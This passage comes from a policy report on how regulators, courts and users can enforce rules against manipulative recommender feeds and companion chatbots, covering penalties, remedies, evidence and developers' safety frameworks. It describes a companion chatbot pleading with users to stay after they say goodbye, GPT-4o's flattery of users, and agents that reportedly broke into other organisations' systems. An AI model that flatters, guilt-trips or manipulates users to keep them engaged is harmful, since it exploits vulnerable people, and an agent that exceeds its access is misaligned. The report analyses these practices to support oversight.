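
A regulator that required the change would need to check it, and could do so in three steps:

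1. It obtains the formula and weights, and the survey questions behind the prediction.
2. It takes a random sample of past sessions and has the company rank them again with *v* set to zero. If the top ten clips hardly change, the new term is there for show.
3. It has the company assign users at random to the old and new rankings for several months, then asks both groups whether their time on the app was well spent.

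The third check is the most informative because it measures the result. *Better Feeds* (2025), a report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, recommends a version of it, in which platforms keep some users out of ranking changes for a long period and publish the comparison. The numbers are manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 52% in the share of people who say yes, each group needs about

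n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.02² = 9,800 answers.

If only 2% of people respond, the platform has to ask 490,000 people in each group, which is feasible for a service with at least 45 million users. The low response rate is a bigger concern because people who answer surveys may differ from those who use the service late into the night. The regulator could compare respondents' logged hours with everyone else's and adjust the results for the difference.

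Regulators would also need to supervise the wording and timing of the question. A rating collected seconds after a clip measures much the same approval as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that helped to make GPT-4o flatter people. An answer given the next morning is closer to a considered judgement, but users may have forgotten most of what they saw.

A feed can also change the judgement it is supposed to follow. The viewer who disliked unfinished clips in January and loved them by June would say in a June survey that their time was well spent. A comparison group on an unprofiled feed would also help here by showing whether similar people developed the same taste without profiling, but the regulator would still have to decide which taste to respect.

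The DSA may already allow such an experiment. Article 35 lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the measures a very large platform can take, and TikTok or Meta could offer to change its recommender's objective as a commitment to settle the Commission's case. Such a commitment would be easier to defend than a statute imposing one formula on every feed, since a news app, a shop and a video platform have good reasons to rank differently. It would also make the company that holds the data responsible for running the trial.

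## Who can enforce the rules, and with what remedies

The European Commission could negotiate a ranking trial with TikTok because it enforces the DSA directly against the largest platforms. No single body has that role for chatbots. Depending on where the user lives and who trained the model, a complaint about the companion chatbot's plea might go to a national authority, the EU's AI Office, a data-protection authority, the FTC, a state attorney general or a civil court. What must be proved varies among them, and some can order much more than others.

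The table shows the highest penalty under each of the main laws. Turnover means worldwide annual turnover unless otherwise noted. Where there are two figures, the higher is normally the limit.

| Law | Who enforces it | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 (manipulation) | National authorities or the AI Office | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 50 (transparency) | National authorities or the AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
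| AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| DSA | The Commission for the largest services, mainly national regulators for the rest | 6% |
| GDPR | National data-protection authorities | €20 million or 4% |
| UCPD | National consumer authorities | In coordinated cross-border cases, a maximum of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned |
| DFA package (proposed) | Adds central enforcement at EU level | 6% |
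| FTC Act, Section 5 | FTC | Nothing for a first breach; about $53,000 for each breach of an earlier order |
| New York's 2025 companion law | State attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | Injured users, in court | $1,000 per violation, or actual damages if higher |
| UK consumer law | CMA | 10% |
| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Cyberspace Administration and other bodies | 200,000 yuan, and suspension of the service |

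Many companion apps come from small companies. Under the AI Act, a smaller business's maximum fine is the lower of the two figures (JURIST, *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes*, 2026). If the company behind the invented companion app had 60 employees and a turnover of €40 million, its maximum fine for breaking the manipulation ban would be 7% of turnover, or €2.8 million. It could still be fined up to €20 million for a serious breach of the GDPR, which has no lower maximum for small companies.

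### National authorities and the manipulation ban

Anyone who believes that a system breaks the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on sale. The authority then has to establish every condition of Article 5(1)(a), including significant harm that is at least reasonably likely. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a case against the companion app would go through these steps:

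1. The authority evaluates the system, and the company has to cooperate.
2. If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company does not do enough, the authority restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. If nobody objects within 30 days, the law treats the measure as justified, and the other countries have to restrict the system too. For most other breaches of the Act, they have three months to object.

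EU product-safety law also lets these authorities obtain products under a cover identity, and the AI Act allows them to do so remotely. An official could therefore open an account posing as a lonely user, say goodnight and see how the chatbot replies.

No manipulation case under Article 5 had become public by early December 2026. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that its enforcement rules took effect only on 2 August 2026. When the Commission asked member states whether the list of bans needed changing, they said they had too little practical experience to judge.

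Some EU member states had not prepared to enforce the AI Act. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), reports that seven months later the Commission's list of national contact points covered 8 of the 27 states.

The European Commission thinks the ban in Article 5 may already cover the most harmful self-help chatbots and AI companions that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in a harmful way. For now, it intends to monitor both and collect evidence.

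### The AI Office and the largest developers

The Digital Omnibus (available on EUR-Lex) gives the EU's AI Office sole responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT, and for systems that form part of a very large platform or search engine, such as TikTok's feed. National authorities remain responsible for companion apps built on another company's model.

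Under this division, two enforcers can be responsible for the same conversation. If a shop put a model developer's own chatbot on its website, the AI Office would deal with the developer and a national authority with the shop. An authority that suspects a breach outside its responsibility can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the Office has four months to say whether it will act.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order changes to these systems, impose the AI Act's fines and make a company's own commitments binding. These powers come from Article 75c, which the Omnibus added to the Act. A company that breaks its binding commitments or refuses an inspection risks periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. The Office has five years to act. If an infringement continued over time, the five years start when it ended, which helps in cases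 where users' dependence builds up over many months.

The AI Office also supervises general-purpose models, whatever product they end up in. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation as one of them. The details are in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can use to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined.

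The Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions influence over several turns of conversation, and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. A signatory has to:

- collect existing evidence on the risk and run its own evaluations of the model;
- work out how the model could cause such harm, and estimate how likely and how severe it would be;
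- compare the result with risk levels that it defined in advance, and decide whether the risk is acceptable;
- report its reasoning to the AI Office, normally before release, and keep watching the model afterwards.

Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators, unless an exception applies, and report serious incidents. If a model contributed to someone's death, the initial report is due within ten days.

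These duties have an advantage over Article 5 because they do not depend on proof that anyone suffered harm. But the definition fits an election campaign run by chatbots much better than it fits a companion chatbot that pleads with one user to stay. A developer could assess its model thoroughly under the Code without testing how it responds when a user says goodnight.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model developers and evaluate their models through an API (a direct software connection) or the source code. Refusing a request for information is itself punishable (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that uses these powers had 36 people just before they took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

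The Office had sent its first requests for information by October. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The requests followed incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Nothing suggests that manipulation prompted the requests, although a company's usage records could later serve as evidence of it. With three dozen people, the Office will also find it hard to investigate both security incidents and manipulative chatbot conversations at the same time.

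### Data-protection and consumer authorities

The best-known European penalty against a companion chatbot is the €5 million GDPR fine that Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, imposed in 2025 on Luka, the American company behind Replika. The Garante had ordered Luka in February 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. It found that Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had given them inadequate information and had no working age check. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, treats age checks as the most immediate test for other companion apps.

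The Garante could check Replika's privacy notice and try to register as a child, without having to show that the chatbot had manipulated anyone. Data-protection law is therefore quicker to enforce than Article 5 of the AI Act, and it allows a larger fine against a small company. But Luka could have corrected all three data-protection failings and kept a chatbot whose messages urged users to stay.

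Consumer authorities can regulate chatbot conversations more directly, because they need only show a likely effect on a consumer's decision. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese chatbot maker DeepSeek in 2025 for not warning users clearly enough that its answers might be false. It closed the case in early 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. The case shows that the UCPD can be applied to chatbots without any new AI law, though the result was modest and concerned disclosure.

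Large cross-border cases are harder because national consumer authorities have to coordinate and each fines under its own law. The package around the proposed Digital Fairness Act would add central enforcement with fines of up to 6% of turnover, as under the DSA. In the United Kingdom, the CMA has been able since April 2025 to decide that a company broke consumer law and fine it without first going to court.

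### The FTC

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they develop companion chatbots and protect children who use them. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had encouraged a study after employees of chatbot companies reportedly warned that their employers were doing too little for young users.

The FTC conducted its inquiry under a power meant for broad studies that have no specific law-enforcement purpose. It can require a company to answer, and it may use what it learns to choose later enforcement targets, but the study itself cannot end in a penalty. No report or case from the inquiry had become public by early December 2026.

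Outside groups have tried to get the FTC to go further. In January 2025, several advocacy groups filed a complaint about Replika, alleging deceptive marketing and designs that fostered dependence, including blurred romantic images that users had to pay to see. That June, a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America complained about chatbots posing as licensed therapists on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. Anyone can file such a complaint, but the FTC doesn't have to act on it.

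The FTC's orders on AI mostly concern what companies said about their products. In August 2026, for instance, the agency announced final orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which will pay $930,000 over false claims about an AI-powered "Active Listening" marketing service (FTC, 2026). Such cases are easier to prove because the agency can compare the advertisement with the product.

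The FTC also can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, and since the Supreme Court's ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) it can't go straight to court for refunds under Section 5 alone. It can get both under more specific statutes, such as the subscription law it used against Amazon. Children's privacy law also allows civil penalties, and TikTok agreed in August 2026 to pay the Justice Department $400 million under it, according to Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*. But no statute of this kind prohibits a companion chatbot from making an adult feel guilty.

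The FTC may even hinder state rules. In July 2026, it proposed a policy statement warning that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A chatbot seems unlikely to deceive anyone by not claiming to be lonely, but a company that dislikes New York's list of forbidden features could still cite the statement to argue that the rules are uncertain.

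### State attorneys general

American states have been more active. Their consumer laws resemble Section 5, but most also let the attorney general seek penalties for a first violation.

Florida has brought the most ambitious chatbot case. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, after opening an investigation that he widened to possible criminal charges (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). The case went to federal court, but in September a judge there sent the consumer-protection claims back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

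On 28 September, Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County (WLRN, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026) for an urgent order. The order would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). No ruling had emerged by early December.

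The suit mainly accuses OpenAI of spurring young people to crime and violence, so it may not settle much about covert persuasion. The remedy, court supervision of the development of every new model, is also far broader than a case about manipulation would need. A judge who found that ChatGPT had misled teenagers could order changes to how it talks to them. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, still expects other plaintiffs to use the complaint as a template, whether or not Florida wins. Kentucky had already sued Character Technologies in January 2026 over the risks its companion chatbots pose to children.

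The states' social media cases have gone much further. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer law, which corresponds to 75,000 violations at $5,000 each. If a court counted every plea from a chatbot separately, the invented companion app could commit 2 million violations in one night, with penalties of $10 billion at New Mexico's rate. A court would probably look for a more sensible unit, such as the number of users affected, but state laws seldom specify which one to use.

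In August, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). The agreement came during a trial over whether Meta had hidden or played down harm to minors (Law360, *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*). Twenty-nine states were suing in that case (Deese, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*, 2026).

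Meta must also change Instagram and Facebook, as ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports. TechRadar's *Meta settles its alleged social media harm case for $18B* suggests that the changes may be almost impossible to enforce. Some changes are easier to enforce than others. Anyone with a test account can check whether videos autoplay, but not whether the ranking model still promotes content that keeps 14-year-olds awake.

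### Private lawsuits

A user who sues has to prove more than a regulator does, because the user must link the company's conduct to their own injury. A user could not do that with the logs from the companion app's farewell test. Individual claims are stronger when a long record of conversations precedes a serious injury.

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle lawsuits brought by families in several states, including Megan Garcia's. Mills counts five cases. The terms are confidential. The families avoided a trial and years of appeals, but no court decided whether the chatbot was defective, and the public did not see most of the evidence about how Character Technologies had trained and tested it.

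In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, to a 20-year-old woman who had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Her lawyers focused on features such as infinite scroll to avoid the federal law that shields platforms from liability for other people's posts. Meta and YouTube disputed the verdict. The award mattered to companies of their size because thousands of similar claims were pending.

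Chatbot companies can't so easily claim that somebody else wrote the words, but they can argue that a chatbot isn't a product and so can't be a defective product. OpenAI made this argument in October 2026 when it asked a federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The court in the Garcia case partly rejected this argument, but its ruling doesn't bind other courts.

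State chatbot laws can let users recover damages without proving how much they lost. California's SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal costs. If 5,000 Californians had valid claims for one violation each, the hypothetical company would owe at least $5 million, more than its maximum fine under Article 5. However, SB 243 mostly requires notices and crisis protocols, so few of those claims could be based on the plea. Oregon's law does address such tactics when they are used on minors, and it also allows private suits from January 2027.

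In the EU, the AI Act gives individuals a right to complain but no right to compensation. Under the EU's rules on representative actions, qualified consumer groups can sue on behalf of many users when a company breaks the Act. A new Product Liability Directive will also apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm, so a dependent user with a diagnosis would have a much better claim than one who only lost some sleep. If a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court can presume that its product was defective.

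### What each remedy would change

These enforcers can combine remedies, and for a learned system the combination matters. The table applies each remedy to the companion app.

| Remedy | Who can obtain it | Likely effect on the plea |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | Most authorities | Makes the plea less profitable, but leaves the company to choose the cure |
| Design change | EU authorities, attorneys general, courts; the FTC through an order | Can stop pleas after a clear goodbye |
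| Refunds or damages | Attorneys general, users; the FTC in some cases | Little for people who paid nothing and have no diagnosed injury |
| Deletion of data or models | The FTC, data-protection authorities | Removes what the company learned, if the authority can identify where it is stored |
| Outside access | The AI Office, DSA regulators, courts | Shows whether the pleas continue, and who receives them |
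| Independent monitor | Courts and settlements | Keeps checking after each update |

Deleting what a system has learned may not be enough if the system can learn the same behavior again. In 2021, the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models that it had built with users' photos without proper consent. The unlawful data had produced the whole model. The companion company's program, by contrast, left the language model unchanged and only recorded which farewell did best. Deleting the record would end that farewell, but the program could find an equally effective one within a week if it kept the same measure of success.

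An order that forbids a particular sentence has the same weakness. A better order would name the result, for instance that the chatbot must not try to keep a user who has clearly said goodbye, and require regular tests. The AI Office could make a company's promise to meet such a requirement binding and charge the company for each day it failed to comply. The company might object that no model follows an instruction every time. The order could allow for that by requiring the company to find and correct failures quickly, without permitting them.

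Somebody also has to keep checking compliance after the publicity fades. When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order, it required regular reviews by an independent assessor. Amazon's settlement over Prime also pays for an outside supervisor, but only to oversee the refunds. For a chatbot, a monitor would need access to new versions before release and to a sample of real conversations afterwards. The company would normally pay the monitor, so the authority should have a say in whom the company hires.

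### Getting the evidence

An enforcer who wants to prove learned manipulation needs three kinds of evidence, and the company usually holds all of them.

Conversation logs show what the chatbot said, how users responded and whether it treated some users differently. They can directly prove a false statement or an obstructed cancellation, but they are weaker evidence that a user changed their mind.

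Reward definitions show what training encouraged. For a feed, these are the ranking formula and its weights, and for a chatbot they include the instructions to human raters, the reward models and the company's rules for choosing between versions. They matter most for the disputed word "purposefully" in Article 5, although a reward for longer sessions doesn't prove that the model learned to delay goodbyes.

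A company's test results are the best evidence of whether its system caused an effect, particularly when the company assigned users at random. They can also show what the company knew, as the testers' doubts about OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update did. Regulators should ask for the tests a company stopped early as well as those it finished, because it might have stopped a test to avoid confirming a worrying trend.

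Privacy is the main limit on access to the logs. People tell companion chatbots about illnesses, affairs and family members who never consented to any use of their information. Removing names doesn't solve this, since someone who mentions a rare disease and a small town may still be recognisable. Deleting conversations quickly protects users' privacy, but it also destroys evidence of what the company did to them.

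American courts have already weighed these interests in a copyright dispute. The New York Times and other publishers sought ChatGPT conversations as evidence of how it used their articles. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but in January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A manipulation case would need far fewer, perhaps 30,000 even for a rare tactic. But it would need more context for each one, including earlier sessions and what the system had inferred about the user, which would make it harder to keep users anonymous.

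An authority could reduce the risk to users' privacy by examining logs on the company's own computers and taking away only counts and a few redacted examples. Users can also volunteer their conversations. The GDPR entitles them to a copy of their personal data, and that copy would help with an individual claim or a consumer group's investigation. But volunteers are not a random sample, and the most dependent users may be the least willing to share their chats.

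Companies protect reward definitions and test results as trade secrets. This generally restricts publication more than inspection, since authorities can read the documents but must keep them confidential. Confidentiality is harder to handle when several companies are involved. If an app company gave the AI Office documents about a model it had bought, the model maker would want to see them before answering any allegations. The procedural rules for fines on model makers (on EUR-Lex) require the Commission to decide for each document whether the right to be heard outweighs the harm disclosure would cause.

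Researchers have weaker rights. Article 40 of the DSA lets vetted researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, but a platform can ask to narrow the request if it would put trade secrets at risk. The Commission has enforced the easier part of the article, on public data. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers and partly for the misleading blue tick, and X has challenged the fine in court. Researchers have no similar right to data from a companion app that hosts only private conversations, so they have to buy accounts and pose as users, as De Freitas and colleagues did.

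### What developers have promised

Some developers voluntarily test for manipulation, though their commitments vary considerably. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that would trigger extra safeguards. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe, large-scale harm. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

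In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the same model changed many more minds about an investment than information cards did. The two findings are consistent, because the threshold concerns severe harm across society, while the participants risked only a small bonus. A model can therefore stay below the threshold and still be persuasive enough to worry a consumer authority.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The first version of the framework, published in December 2023, had listed it as one of four main risks, and the company had rated GPT-4o a medium risk in that category. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other means, such as its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Ten days after removing the category, it finished rolling out a version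 of GPT-4o that flattered users. The old category would probably have missed the flattery too, since it was mainly about changing people's opinions, so its removal didn't cause that failure.

In October 2025, OpenAI returned part of the subject to its safety testing by adding emotional reliance to the standard tests for new models. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then reported. This test is more relevant to the companion chatbot's plea than either company's threshold for large-scale persuasion.

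A company can rewrite its own safety framework whenever it likes, and OpenAI changed its framework so that it no longer tracks persuasion. The FTC could treat a false public promise about testing as deception, but a promise is no longer false once the company publicly withdraws it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but only for catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. The EU's Code of Practice is the firmest constraint so far. OpenAI signed it, so the company must still assess harmful manipulation for the AI Office.
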